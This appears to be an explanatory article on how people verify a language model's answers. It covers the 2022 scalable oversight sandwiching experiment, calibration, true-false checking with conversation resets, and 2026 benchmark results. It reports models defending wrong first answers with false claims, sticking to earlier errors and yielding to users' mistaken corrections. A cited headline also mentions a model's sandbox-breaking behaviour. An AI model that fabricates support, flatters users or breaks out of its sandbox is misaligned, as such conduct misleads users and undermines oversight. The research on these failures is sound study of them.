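# How people learn to trust and verify a language model's answers

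## The experiment in which these habits were recorded

In 2022, researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, recorded some of the habits people use to decide whether to believe a language model's answers. Ten paid participants answered exam and reading questions with a model's help. A language model learns from large amounts of text and answers questions in words. The text contains more medicine, law and history than any one person could read, but also a good deal of outdated research and uninformed discussion. The model's answer to a hard question is often better than the user's own guess, but it is sometimes wrong and just as fluent. Someone who knew the subject could tell the difference, but would have less reason to ask. People who consult a doctor or a lawyer face a similar difficulty and rely on licences, reputations and second opinions. Users of language models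 have had to work out their own ways of deciding what to believe.

### Scalable oversight and sandwiching

The researchers were studying scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines this as the problem of supervising AI systems that may be better than their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. An older definition, from 2016, describes it as the problem of making good use of limited human oversight in training a model. The subject is still largely experimental. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports progress in limited scenarios but no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production.

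Experiments on how people verify a model's answers are hard to score if the model outperforms everyone, because nobody can mark its work. Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed a way round this, starting with the example of health advice from GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 had been trained on a vast amount of text about symptoms and remedies, perhaps enough to give better advice than strangers on an internet forum, but by default it tended to write like one of them. To study how people might draw out the better advice, researchers would choose a task that the model does better than one group of people but worse than experts. The less capable group then tries to get results from the model that match the experts' own. Cotra called this sandwiching. For example, people who cannot program might supervise a model that writes code, or people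 who know only one of two languages might supervise a translation between them. Replying to a comment on the post, Cotra endorsed the strict condition that the experts and their data stay out of the training process altogether. Researchers still use the design. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies it to people with little software expertise who steer a model as it writes a requirements document.

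Bowman and colleagues relaxed Cotra's proposal in two ways. Their participants could only talk to the model, whereas Cotra had imagined that non-experts might also retrain it. They also used published answer keys instead of live experts, so the tasks had to be multiple-choice tests.

### The questions, the participants and the chat window

One of the two tests was MMLU, a set of 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects. For *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), students gathered the questions from free online sources, including practice papers for the American medical licensing examination. One question describes a patient with low blood calcium after a thyroid operation and asks which damaged blood vessel caused it. Random guessing would score 25%. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues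 estimated that experts would score about 90%, based partly on real exam results and partly on educated guesses. The Anthropic team expected the model to supply specialised knowledge and the participants to be better than the model at putting it together.

The other test, *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), consists of four-option questions about texts of 1,500 to 6,000 words, mostly science fiction stories and magazine articles. The question writers read each text in full, and other readers then checked that every question had a single best answer. A separate group had 40 seconds with the text and five more to choose an answer. On half of the questions, most of this group answered wrongly, so a quick keyword search is often not enough. Readers without a time limit got 93.5% right by majority vote. In the Anthropic experiment, the texts averaged about 5,000 words, which would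 ordinarily take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had five minutes for each question, so even capable readers were non-experts on the text, as the design required.

Surge AI, a data-labelling company, recruited five people for each test and paid them at least $20 an hour. The participants earned nothing extra for correct answers, but Bowman and colleagues describe them as making a serious effort and sending pages of comments. Each participant answered 100 questions with the model, then a different 100 without the model, web search or any other outside source.

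Participants worked on a screen with a chat pane beside the question and its four options. The software did not send the question to the model, so participants had to decide what to ask and how to word it. For QuALITY, the software did place the whole text at the start of the conversation. A reset button started a new conversation. Participants could still scroll up to the old exchange, but the model no longer had access to its earlier answers, so participants could ask the question again without the first answer influencing the second. They rated their confidence in each answer on a five-point scale from 25%, a pure guess among four options, to "certain".

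After every question, the screen showed the correct answer. This departed from the situation the experiment was meant to imitate, in which a person has no answer key. Bowman and colleagues accepted the compromise because they wanted participants to notice which approaches worked and to try more of them. The feedback did little to improve accuracy within the experiment, as participants scored on average only 0.7% better in the second half of their assisted work than in the first.

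The model had 52 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Anthropic had trained it further on human ratings of its replies to make it a helpful chat assistant.

### Results

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. For "best automatic prompting", the researchers had the model write out its reasoning 20 times, used a second model to pick the most promising attempt, and then asked for an answer based on that attempt. For MMLU, they also put five solved examples before the question.

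| Condition | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| People alone, weighted vote | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Model asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model with best automatic prompting | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| People with the model, weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts or untimed readers (published figures) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

On both tests, people using the model beat the best automatic prompting by about ten percentage points. Every participant counted in the results scored above 71% with the model's help. On MMLU, people alone and the model alone happened to score the same, and together they scored 18 points higher. Copying cannot explain that gain, because a participant who always took the model's direct answer would have scored about 57%. Participants may have drawn better answers out of the model by questioning it, or they may have kept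 their own answers where they knew the subject and taken the model's elsewhere. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) later examined the second possibility in the same data.

The weighted vote combined the four participants' answers to one question. For each option, the researchers multiplied the probabilities that the four people had given it, and the option with the highest product won. Each person's remaining probability was split evenly among the options they didn't choose, so someone who chose B with 60% confidence gave about 13% to each of the other three. Suppose two people choose B at 42%, a third chooses C at 80%, and the fourth gives every option 25%, which doesn't affect the result. The first three give B a product of 0.42 × 0.42 × 0.067, or about 0.012, and C a product of 0.193 × 0.193 × 0.80, or about 0.030. C wins because the third person is much more confident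 than the first two. Voting added nine points to the assisted scores on QuALITY and fewer than three on MMLU.

The samples are small (a score of 78% on 100 questions has a standard error of about four points), and the assisted and unaided conditions used different questions. The advantage of people using the model is probably real on both tests, but its exact size is uncertain.

### Confidence and calibration

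Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the answers are right. If someone is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 answers they give at 80% confidence are correct. Bowman and colleagues measured the mismatch by grouping answers into the five confidence levels, taking the gap between confidence and accuracy at each level, and averaging the gaps.

Help from the model raised confidence on both tests, but it brought confidence closer to accuracy only on QuALITY. People working alone on QuALITY were underconfident, reporting an average confidence of 38% and answering 48.6% of questions correctly. With the model, they reported 75% and scored 76.8%, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 17 points to 7. On MMLU, unaided participants reported 54% and scored 57.2%. With the model, they reported 80% and scored 75.4%, and the average gap doubled from 6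 points to 12. A plausible reason is that QuALITY participants could look things up in the text, while MMLU participants could check the model's claims only against their own knowledge.

The clearest case is the weighted vote, which reached its maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 MMLU questions but was right on 81% of those. On QuALITY it reached the maximum on 89 questions and was right on 88% of them. If 99% were accurate, each of these groups would contain about one error. Instead they contained about 16 of the vote's 22 mistakes on MMLU and 11 of its 14 on QuALITY. Anyone who rechecked only the low-confidence answers would have missed most of the mistakes.

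Some of this excess probably comes from the arithmetic. If the products are rescaled to add up to 100%, four people who each pick the same option at 60% reach a joint confidence above 99%. That would be justified if their judgments were independent, but all four had consulted the same model, and a false claim that persuaded one of them could easily persuade the rest. The answer keys account for a little more. Even careful readers with unlimited time disagreed with the QuALITY key on 6.5% of questions, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a review that found invalid questions in several parts of MMLU. Neither explanation removes the problem. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept false claims that sounded confident and plausible, and concluded that the method was not reliable enough for high-stakes use.

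### Limits of the design

The results cover four people per test because the researchers dropped one high scorer from each group of five. Without the model, the dropped MMLU participant had scored 84%, against 57% for the other four, and the dropped QuALITY participant had scored 89%, against 49%. Both had beaten the model's best result, so they were not the non-experts that sandwiching requires. Bowman and colleagues could not fully rule out cheating but thought it more likely that the first was unusually good at trivia and the second at speed-reading. They also acknowledged that a model is least likely to help people who already do very well alone, and that leaving them out makes such cases harder to see. Even the remaining MMLU participants' unaided score of 57.2% was well above the 34.5% that Hendrycks and colleagues had measured for crowd workers.

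Multiple-choice questions are also easier to answer than most real questions. One of the four options on the screen is always correct, and a participant can find it by ruling out the other three. Someone who asks a model for advice on a contract has no such list. Multiple-choice questions are common on the web, too, so the model's training data probably included many similar ones.

The evidence for the habits is weaker than the evidence for the scores. Bowman and colleagues drew the habits from conversation transcripts and from notes that participants shared, and did not assign some participants to use a habit and others to avoid it. Participants who wrote that a certain way of asking worked well were informed, because they had just seen 100 correct answers, but their testimony does not show how many points the habit added, if any.

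The model is also out of date. According to Stanford HAI, the leading models now meet or exceed the human baseline on MMLU, and the top 15 all score above 87% on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor with ten options per question. *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models* (Laitenberger, Manning and Liu, 2025) reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered 91.2% of QuALITY questions correctly when given the whole text. The 2022 model scored 59.2% when asked directly. A person who copied GPT-4o's answers would have outscored the 2022 participants' weighted vote of 86.0%. On these two tests, leading models no longer fall between the participants and the experts, and the 2022 accuracy figures are now only of historical interest. The difficulty of checking a source that knows more than its user now arises on harder questions.

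### The habits, and the terms for reliance

The transcripts and notes show three main habits, parts of which the researchers had already suggested in their written instructions. Participants came to trust the model's statements of fact but distrust its long chains of reasoning and especially its arithmetic. On MMLU, they asked the model about each answer option as a separate true-false question and reset the conversation after each one. On QuALITY, they asked the model for quotations relevant to the question and then looked for them in the text. An average MMLU conversation had 10.9 turns and 2.0 resets, while an average QuALITY conversation had 6.3 turns and 0.1 resets. The time limit probably shaped these differences between the two tasks.

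Such habits are meant to produce what researchers call appropriate reliance, which means accepting a model's right answers and rejecting its wrong ones. Over-reliance means accepting wrong answers, and under-reliance means rejecting right ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that measure these things and separate them from trust. Trust is an attitude towards a system, while reliance is what a person does with a particular piece of advice. Someone can distrust a system and still rely on it because they have no other source. A person who accepts everything from a very accurate model will get most answers right but will also accept all its mistakes, so a person's high accuracy does not prove appropriate reliance.

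Reliance is harder to measure than to define because, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out, a person whose final answer matches the model's may have already reached it alone. One remedy is to ask for an answer both before and after the advice. Bowman and colleagues collected only one answer per question, at the end of the conversation, and used other questions for the unaided condition. A participant in their data may have answered wrongly by believing a false claim or by rejecting a true one, and the accuracy scores don't distinguish between the two.

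## Trusting facts and doubting long reasoning and arithmetic

The MMLU participants tended to trust the model's facts and doubt its long reasoning and arithmetic, as the notes quoted by Bowman and colleagues show. One participant wrote that the model retrieved historical facts well and seemed to "excel when there is only one answer to a (non-math) question". Another noticed that it could do calculus "despite being subpar with arithmetic".

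The QuALITY participants also found the model more helpful on what happened in a story than on what the story meant. When they asked for a story's message, or why nobody would want to live on its planet, the model tended to invent things or rely on very weak hints in the text.

A single exam question often mixes these types of work. A question about a drug dose may need a fact (the usual dose per kilogram), some reasoning (whether the patient's kidney disease changes it) and a multiplication. Someone who sees only a wrong final answer cannot tell which part failed.

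### How errors accumulate

Suppose each step in a chain of reasoning is right with probability p, errors are independent, and nobody corrects them. The probability that all n steps are right is then p^n, which the table gives as a percentage.

| Steps in the chain | 95% per step | 99% per step | 99.9% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 99 | 99.9 |
| 5 | 77 | 95 | 99.5 |
| 10 | 60 | 90 | 99 |
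| 20 | 36 | 82 | 98 |
| 50 | 8 | 61 | 95 |

Recalling a fact takes one step, so a model that gets each step right 95% of the time will get about 95 of 100 facts right but only about 36 of 100 twenty-step arguments. The participants' rule could therefore be sound even if the model is no worse at a step of reasoning than at recalling a fact.

By the same formula, such a rule can quickly go out of date as accuracy per step improves. At 95% accuracy per step, a chain is more likely wrong than right once it has 14 steps, compared with 693 steps at 99.9%.

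Real chains break both assumptions. A model that misreads a question at the start will probably get several later steps wrong. When errors cluster like this, more chains come out entirely right than the formula predicts for the same average reliability. People can also catch mistakes. If a checker finds and repairs four out of five wrong steps, the error rate falls from 5% to 1% per step, and the chance that a twenty-step chain is entirely right rises from 36% to 82%.

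Bowman and colleagues do not explain why their model could do calculus, which people think of as harder because they learn it later, and still get arithmetic wrong. A likely reason is the number of steps. The model had no calculator and produced numbers as it produced words, by predicting likely text. Many textbooks state that the derivative of x³ is 3x², and applying the rule takes one step. Probably none of them gives the product of 4,817 and 392. Working it out by hand takes twelve single-digit multiplications as well as carrying and adding, and one wrong digit makes the result wrong.

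Something similar may explain the trouble with interpretation. A character's name usually appears in a single sentence of the story, while the story's message depends on many passages and on how the reader weighs them.

### Definitions first, the whole question last

MMLU participants found it helpful to ask for specific facts and definitions before asking for help with the whole question. One explained that this kept them from getting "primed into believing false answers". Bowman and colleagues connect this remark with a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and others, who found that people and AI systems do worse together when the system presents its answer before the person has tried the problem.

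Bowman and colleagues published two randomly chosen MMLU conversations, and one of them contains the whole procedure. The question concerns a widower who sells farmland to a development company in 1960. The deed says that anyone who later subdivides the land must keep to lots of at least two acres, for single-family houses only. Participants had to say whether this restriction was an easement, an affirmative covenant, a covenant for quiet enjoyment or a negative covenant. (A covenant is a binding promise, here one written into a deed.)

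The participant first described the sale without giving the four options and asked what the restriction was. The model called it a restrictive covenant, which was reasonable but not one of the options. The participant asked for other names, and the model gave five, including "deed restriction" and "land use restriction", but none of those was an option either.

The participant then reset the conversation and asked for definitions without mentioning the widower. The model defined a negative covenant as a promise not to do certain things, an affirmative covenant as a promise to take a specific action, and a covenant for quiet enjoyment as a promise that a landlord will not disturb a tenant. The participant asked which of these would cover a restriction on lot size and type of dwelling, and the model chose the negative covenant. The participant asked about easements only after that, and the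 model defined them as rights to use another person's land, for instance to lay utility lines. After a second reset, the participant pasted in the scenario again, this time with all four options. The model again chose the negative covenant, which was correct.

The definitions let the participant settle a legal question without legal training. A rule against small lots forbids something, so it fits the definition of a negative covenant. The resets also helped, because the last answer came from a conversation that contained neither the definitions nor the earlier choice, so the model was not simply staying consistent with what it had already said. But it was the same model throughout, so an error learned in training would have remained after both resets.

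The procedure gave the participant a reason to accept the model's answer. It probably did not change the answer in this case, since the model picked the right option as soon as it had all four.

Participants also did not always follow the procedure. In the other published conversation, about the sociologist Max Weber, the participant did not ask for any definitions. They asked the question twice without the options, resetting in between, then reset again and asked it with the options.

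### Why participants asked for steps they distrusted

Participants who doubted the model's long reasoning also asked the model to provide it. One recommended getting the formula first and then having the model "walk the user through each arithmetic step".

This is less contradictory than it sounds, because seeing the steps lets someone check them one at a time instead of having to accept or reject the conclusion whole. Arithmetic is among the easiest things to check, since anyone can redo a multiplication. The user then acts as the checker in the calculation above, repairing most of the errors before they spread. This works only if the user does check, because written reasoning can also persuade people of a wrong answer.

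Writing out its reasoning also seems to have helped the model. It answered 61.9% of MMLU questions correctly with five solved examples and no reasoning, and 65.6% with the best automatic prompting, which added written reasoning and a choice among 20 attempts. Bowman and colleagues did not measure how much of the gain came from each.

The same change made the model's confidence (the probability it gave to its answers) much less informative. The average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 4 points to 16 on MMLU, and from 7 to 17 on QuALITY. Participants were right to want the steps without treating the model's final confidence as evidence that its answer was correct.

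Users can introduce errors when they try to correct a model's reasoning. The model reliably revised its assumptions when a participant pointed out an error, so it remained useful after a mistake. But it also accepted corrections from participants who had misunderstood. When a user "corrects" a sound step, the later steps build on the new error.

### Facts that the user cannot inspect

Participants could check a sum by redoing it, but they had no similar way to check a fact. To someone who has never studied property law, a false definition of an easement looks as plausible as a correct one. Participants saw the correct answer after every question, so they based their trust in the model's facts on how often those facts had led them to the right option. They could infer little from this record about whether the next fact was true.

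Bowman and colleagues give an example of how this fails. The question was which form of leadership had produced the most work in a 1939 experiment by the psychologist Kurt Lewin and two colleagues. It seemed to be the sort of question that participants considered safe, with one answer and no mathematics. The participant first asked for the facts of the experiment, as the procedure recommends. The model's account described children who were more cooperative and more satisfied in a democratic setting, but left out how much they had produced. Its answers in fresh conversations were that the democratic group had been the most productive and that authoritarian leadership had not produced the most work. The participant chose "democratic", but the correct answer was "authoritarian".

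The false replies included a place, a date and a psychological explanation of the result, and they read much like the correct definitions in the covenant conversation. Comparing the replies carefully would have revealed a contradiction, but a non-expert who read any one of them had no obvious reason to doubt it.

### Mathematics and long reasoning in 2026

The weakness that participants noticed most has largely disappeared from leading models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Formalizing a proof means writing it so that a computer can check every step. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions another recent formalization, of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

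One assumption behind p^n is that errors go uncorrected, which doesn't hold for formal proofs. The computer rejects an invalid step and the model can try again, so a very long chain can be sound even if the model often makes mistakes.

Models now also do long calculations that nobody has formalized, whereas participants in 2022 had learned not to trust the model with much shorter ones. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a long calculation from theoretical physics. In 1983, physicists established that black holes form abruptly as certain large hypothetical universes heat up. A 2003 calculation for very small ones was too laborious to finish. Fable 5.2 completed it, largely on its own, and found that the change is abrupt there too.

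Ordinary users see the change on everyday problems. For *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math* (2026), The Korea Times gave three AI tools the newest South Korean university entrance exam. Claude Opus 5.5, a paid model, answered all 46 mathematics questions correctly. It solved most of them without running code, but for two questions about probability and statistics it wrote a short program that tried every possible combination. Such a program avoids language models' old difficulty with digits because the computer does the arithmetic.

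The free tools did less well. Perplexity got 44 questions right and one wrong, and left one unanswered. ChatGPT got 32 right and two wrong, and marked 12 answers as unconfirmed. The newspaper did not control the settings or the use of tools, so the results can't be used to rank the products. But they suggest that how well AI does maths for a person still depends on the version and on whether it can run code. ChatGPT's warnings were also worth heeding, since 32 of the 34 answers it gave without one were correct.

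Even small models now handle school arithmetic. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reports that the 4-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 answered 94% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of word problems that take several steps of arithmetic. This version has a thirteenth as many parameters as the 2022 model.

### Errors of fact in 2026

The same small model correctly answered 18% of the questions in PopQA, which asks about people, places and works, many of them obscure. A Qwen3 model eight times as large scored 96% on GSM8K and 88% on MATH, a set of competition problems, but only 28% on PopQA. This is probably because a model can use one method to multiply any pair of numbers, but has to learn each singer's birthplace separately.

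Other tests show the same pattern. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compares 21 models, whose median scores were 93.8% on GSM8K and 2.9% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. *Thomson* (2026) describes a cleaned version of SimpleQA as a test of recall without tools, using questions with a single indisputable answer. The 2022 participant thought the model did best on questions much like these, but a single answer and no mathematics are no longer good signs that a model will get a question right.

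These scores exaggerate how often people will meet a false fact, because researchers deliberately pick hard questions. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) notes that leading models increasingly give the same standard answers to common questions, so its test uses facts that few texts mention. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026), every model tested got between 98.5% and 99.5% of the questions right when the answers were in its memory. A model's accuracy now seems to depend more on how widely people have written about a fact than on whether the question has one answer. Users can often guess, for example, that thousands of texts mention a country's capital but perhaps only one mentions the treasurer of a local society in 1974.

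A user also needs to know how often a model answers when it should have declined. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures this with difficult factual questions from fields such as law, health and business. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining doesn't lower a model's score and random guessing doesn't raise it. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, with 68% right, and a net score of 46, which implies that it got about 22% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon, a Google model, had the highest net score, 54. Of the questions it didn't get right, it answered only 11% incorrectly and declined or partly answered the rest.

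The table compares these two with Gemini 3 Pro, which led the original version of the test in November 2025, using the figures in The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The percentages of wrong answers are approximate and calculated from the published scores. The last column ignores partial answers.

| Model | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Declined or partial (%) | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers (%) |
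|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | 53 | 40 | 7 | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) | 68 | 22 | 10 | 24 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (2026) | 59 | 5 | 37 | 7 |

Models have improved a good deal in a year, probably by more than the table suggests, because the 2026 version of the test dropped questions that had become too easy. The two newer models would suit different users. Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly, but about a quarter of its answers on this test are wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon leaves more than a third of the questions without a full answer, but it is safer for someone who cannot check an answer.

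Results are similar on questions written by people. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model answered 60.1% of a set of hard questions correctly and was "unsure" on 12.9%, which leaves 27% wrong.

A newer version of a model can be less cautious about answering. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 declined factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones, with hardly any change in its net score. A user who had learned that Mythos 5 usually knew the answer when it gave one would have trusted Mythos 5.1 a little too much.

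All these tests measure memory alone. Many chat products can now search the web, but models don't always search when they need to. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* also used questions that models could not be expected to answer from memory. Without search, models got 19% to 39% of them right, largely because they often declined to answer. When search was available, GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast used it on at least 90% of these questions and on only 1% of those they could answer from memory. A model from the French company Mistral searched on only 20% of the questions that called for it. People checking an obscure fact from a chat assistant can therefore start by finding out whether the assistant looked it up.

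Even a model that can search makes mistakes when a task takes many searches. On such tasks in *LongSearchEval* (2026), the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, had an answer precision of about 68%, meaning that nearly a third of what it returned did not count as correct.

### Being right every time

One right answer shows that a model can answer a question, but a user also needs to know whether it will answer correctly next time. Kelly and colleagues built *Humanity's First Exam* to measure the difference. Its 544 questions come in families of four close variants, and most people find them easy. One example is counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The first question in each family qualified only if at least one of five models answered it wrong in at least one of four tries.

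The five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. When they had to be right on every repeated try and every variant in a family, their average fell to 85.8%. Much of this drop could come from the same multiplication that makes long chains fragile, since four independent tries with a 97% chance of success each will all succeed only 89% of the time. Weaker models fell much further. Across the 18 models, the gap between solving a family at least once and solving it every time ranged from 8 to 80 percentage points.

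Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. The exam is a poor measure of arithmetic because only 12 of its 544 questions test basic calculation. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that leading models had made significant progress on the exam in the previous six months.

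The wording of a question can also affect whether a model gets a sum right. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* tested models on reworded GSM8K problems. The median model failed at least one rewording of 18% of the problems it had originally solved, and solved at least one rewording of 64% of those it had originally failed. The first figure ranged from 8% for the most robust model to 82% for the least robust. Rewording a question is therefore an easy way to check whether a correct-looking answer is stable, though a model can be wrong in every wording.

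In practical work, language models often make errors before they start calculating. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes a test in which models must give figures from real spreadsheets and reports, such as California's Medicaid spending on medical transport. OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. The model has to select the right numbers before adding them up, so it can add correctly and still give a wrong answer.

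The 2022 advice to doubt a model's arithmetic no longer applies to written problems given to a leading model, especially one that can run code. Length alone is also no longer a good reason to reject a model's argument. A user who has time to check only part of an argument should start with the figures the model took from a file and the facts it took from memory. The advice to trust a model's facts still holds for facts that many texts repeat, but it has become bad advice for obscure ones, unless the model has searched and the user can see what it found.

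## Asking about each answer option as a separate true-false question

A user who doubts a fact but cannot look it up can still ask the model about it in more than one way. In a study by Bowman and colleagues, participants answering MMLU questions found that asking a separate true-false question about each answer option helped them spot uncertainty and inconsistency in the model's reasoning. One participant wrote that the replies were more likely to be correct, and that the model was less busy "inventing plausible context to sell the answer to me".

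### The procedure

1. Turn the first option into a complete statement. If the question is which style of leadership produced the most work, the option "authoritarian" becomes "authoritarian leadership produced the most work".
2. Ask the model whether the statement is true or false, without mentioning the other options or which one seems likely.
3. Write down the verdict and reset the conversation.
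4. Do the same for each remaining option, changing nothing else in the wording.
5. Compare the verdicts.

Asking about each option separately keeps the model from choosing by position, because each question contains only one statement. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, shuffled the lettered options of hard science questions and found that part of the model's apparent confidence came from an option's position in the list.

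The check works less well when the wrong options are partly true. The exam question about Max Weber asked why he called all knowledge "value-relevant". The correct option was that theorists interpret the world in terms of their own values. A model shown only the option "knowledge refers to people and their values" might reasonably label it true as well. The user can then list the options labeled true in a new conversation and ask which fits best.

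Checking four options separately takes at least three resets. Participants averaged 2.0 resets per MMLU conversation, so they cannot have checked all four options this way on every question.

### What the verdicts tell the user

Suppose, for illustration, that the model answers "True" 80% of the time when an option is right and 20% of the time when the option is wrong, and that its errors on the four options are independent.

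The model can answer "True" to exactly one option in two ways. It may answer "True" to the right option and "False" to all three wrong ones, with probability 0.8 × 0.8³, or about 0.410. Or it may answer "False" to the right option and "True" to just one of the three wrong ones, with probability 0.2 × 3 × 0.2 × 0.8², or about 0.077. So exactly one "True" appears on about 49% of questions, and on about 84% of those, it marks the right option (0.410 out of 0.486).

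On 10% of questions, the model labels all four options false, so the user learns nothing about which one is right.

On the remaining 41%, the model accepts several options, usually two. When it accepts two, each has a 47% chance of being right, and the two rejected options together have a 6% chance.

A user who always guessed among the remaining options would get 62% of all questions right, so the check is more useful for identifying which answers to trust than for raising the overall score.

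Real models may also be biased towards answering "true" or "false", regardless of the statement. The table compares the model above with two other invented models (all figures are percentages).

| Model | "True" to the right option | "True" to a wrong option | Exactly one "True" | Right when exactly one | No "True" | Several |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lean | 80 | 20 | 49 | 84 | 10 | 41 |
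| Leans towards "False" | 60 | 5 | 57 | 90 | 34 | 9 |
| Leans towards "True" | 95 | 40 | 23 | 90 | 1 | 76 |

A single "True" is equally reliable from either of the leaning models, but the agreeable one seldom gives only one. The second model routinely rejects all four options, which would be surprising from the third.

People tend to agree with statements in surveys regardless of what they believe. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for the same tendency in five models and found that they tended to answer "no" instead. Given two named options for each of 3,394 English questions about legal texts, GPT-4o chose the second 1,265 times. When Braun rephrased the questions so that "no" meant the second option, GPT-4o answered "no" 2,145 times. The other four models also answered "no" more often than they had chosen the second option. Four of the five also said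 "no" more often when asked whether they disagreed, although "no" then meant the opposite.

The lean did not always lower accuracy, and Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish. The tests used only legal texts and models that are now old. Anyone who plans to rely on the check can try a current model on a few questions with known answers to see how it leans.

### Why each option needs a new conversation

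The participants' instructions warned that the model was "very reluctant to contradict itself", so one mistake would often shape its later replies. A language model bases each reply on everything in the conversation so far, including its own earlier answers.

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in which GPT-4 was asked whether 9,677 is a prime number. GPT-4 wrongly answered that it was not and gave the factors as 13 × 745, which is actually 9,685. When asked separately, it recognised that 13 is not a factor of 9,677.

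The researchers wrote 1,500 yes-no questions about prime numbers, American senators and connecting flights. ChatGPT and GPT-4 nearly always began with "yes" or "no" and then explained. When that first word was wrong, they made false claims to support it. The researchers then showed each model its own false claims in a new conversation. ChatGPT identified 67% of them as wrong, and GPT-4 identified 87%.

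The same experiment shows a weakness of true-false questions, which is that a model tends to give its verdict before working through the problem. The models answered every senator question correctly when Zhang and colleagues told them to think step by step, and they made errors on at most 10% of the prime numbers and 30% of the flights. Those models are now outdated, and many current ones reason before they answer. With a model that doesn't, a user can accept a verdict without reasoning on a matter of recall, but should ask for the reasoning first when the statement takes several steps to check.

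Later models have also been less likely to change an answer when they can see it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Google's Gemma 3 which of two latitudes belonged to a city, then asked again in a second message, hiding its first answer in some trials. Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. When the second message contained no advice, it never changed a visible answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview showed the same bias.

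In an easier task, the researchers asked Gemma which of two numbers was even and displayed a wrong answer as the model's own. Gemma changed that answer 74.5% of the time, so it was not simply copying. Sticking to an earlier answer is probably a bigger problem on questions the model finds hard.

A mistake left in the conversation can also make a model fail questions it would otherwise get right. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) found that being good at a problem gave a model little protection. Wrong answers planted in the earlier turns of conversations about geometric shapes lowered the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by an average of 37%. In three small models, accuracy on other tests fell by 10% to 42% after one planted mistake and by 24% to 62% after five.

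In those experiments the model faced the same problem again, whereas someone checking four options asks four different questions. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, tested the effect of one question's answer on another in 22 models with downloadable weights. He planted a "yes" or "no" to one question, such as whether chess is a sport, and measured how it affected the answer to another, such as whether chess is mainly a hobby. The planted answer changed the probability of a "yes" to the other question by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of the models, and by 71 points in the remaining one, which was very small.

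A "yes" usually made the next "yes" more likely in some models and less likely in others. In one model, the usual effect switched from less likely to more likely when Armstrong changed only the opening instructions about the model's role. A user therefore cannot predict the direction of the effect or mentally correct for it.

A true-false check would be especially misleading if accepting one option made the model more likely to reject the next. A user who asked about every option in the same conversation might then see a single "True" mainly because of the order of the questions.

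Explanations may make a model more likely to keep its earlier verdict. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports an experiment in which models were shown their own earlier verdicts on moral questions. On a subset of the questions, models changed their answers about half as often when shown a bare verdict as when shown none, and 37% to 40% as often when the verdict came with written reasons.

### Deference to the user

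The 2022 model stuck to its own mistakes but also accepted participants' wrong corrections. Kumaran and colleagues found both tendencies in Gemma 3. When they told Gemma that another model, whose accuracy they stated, had chosen the other latitude, Gemma's confidence fell about 2.6 times as far as probability theory would justify. When the other model agreed, Gemma's confidence rose by roughly the right amount.

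Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, separated the effect of objecting from the effect of naming an answer. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, first answered 200 trivia questions and got about 60% right. Tran then continued each conversation in several ways:

| The user's next message | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|
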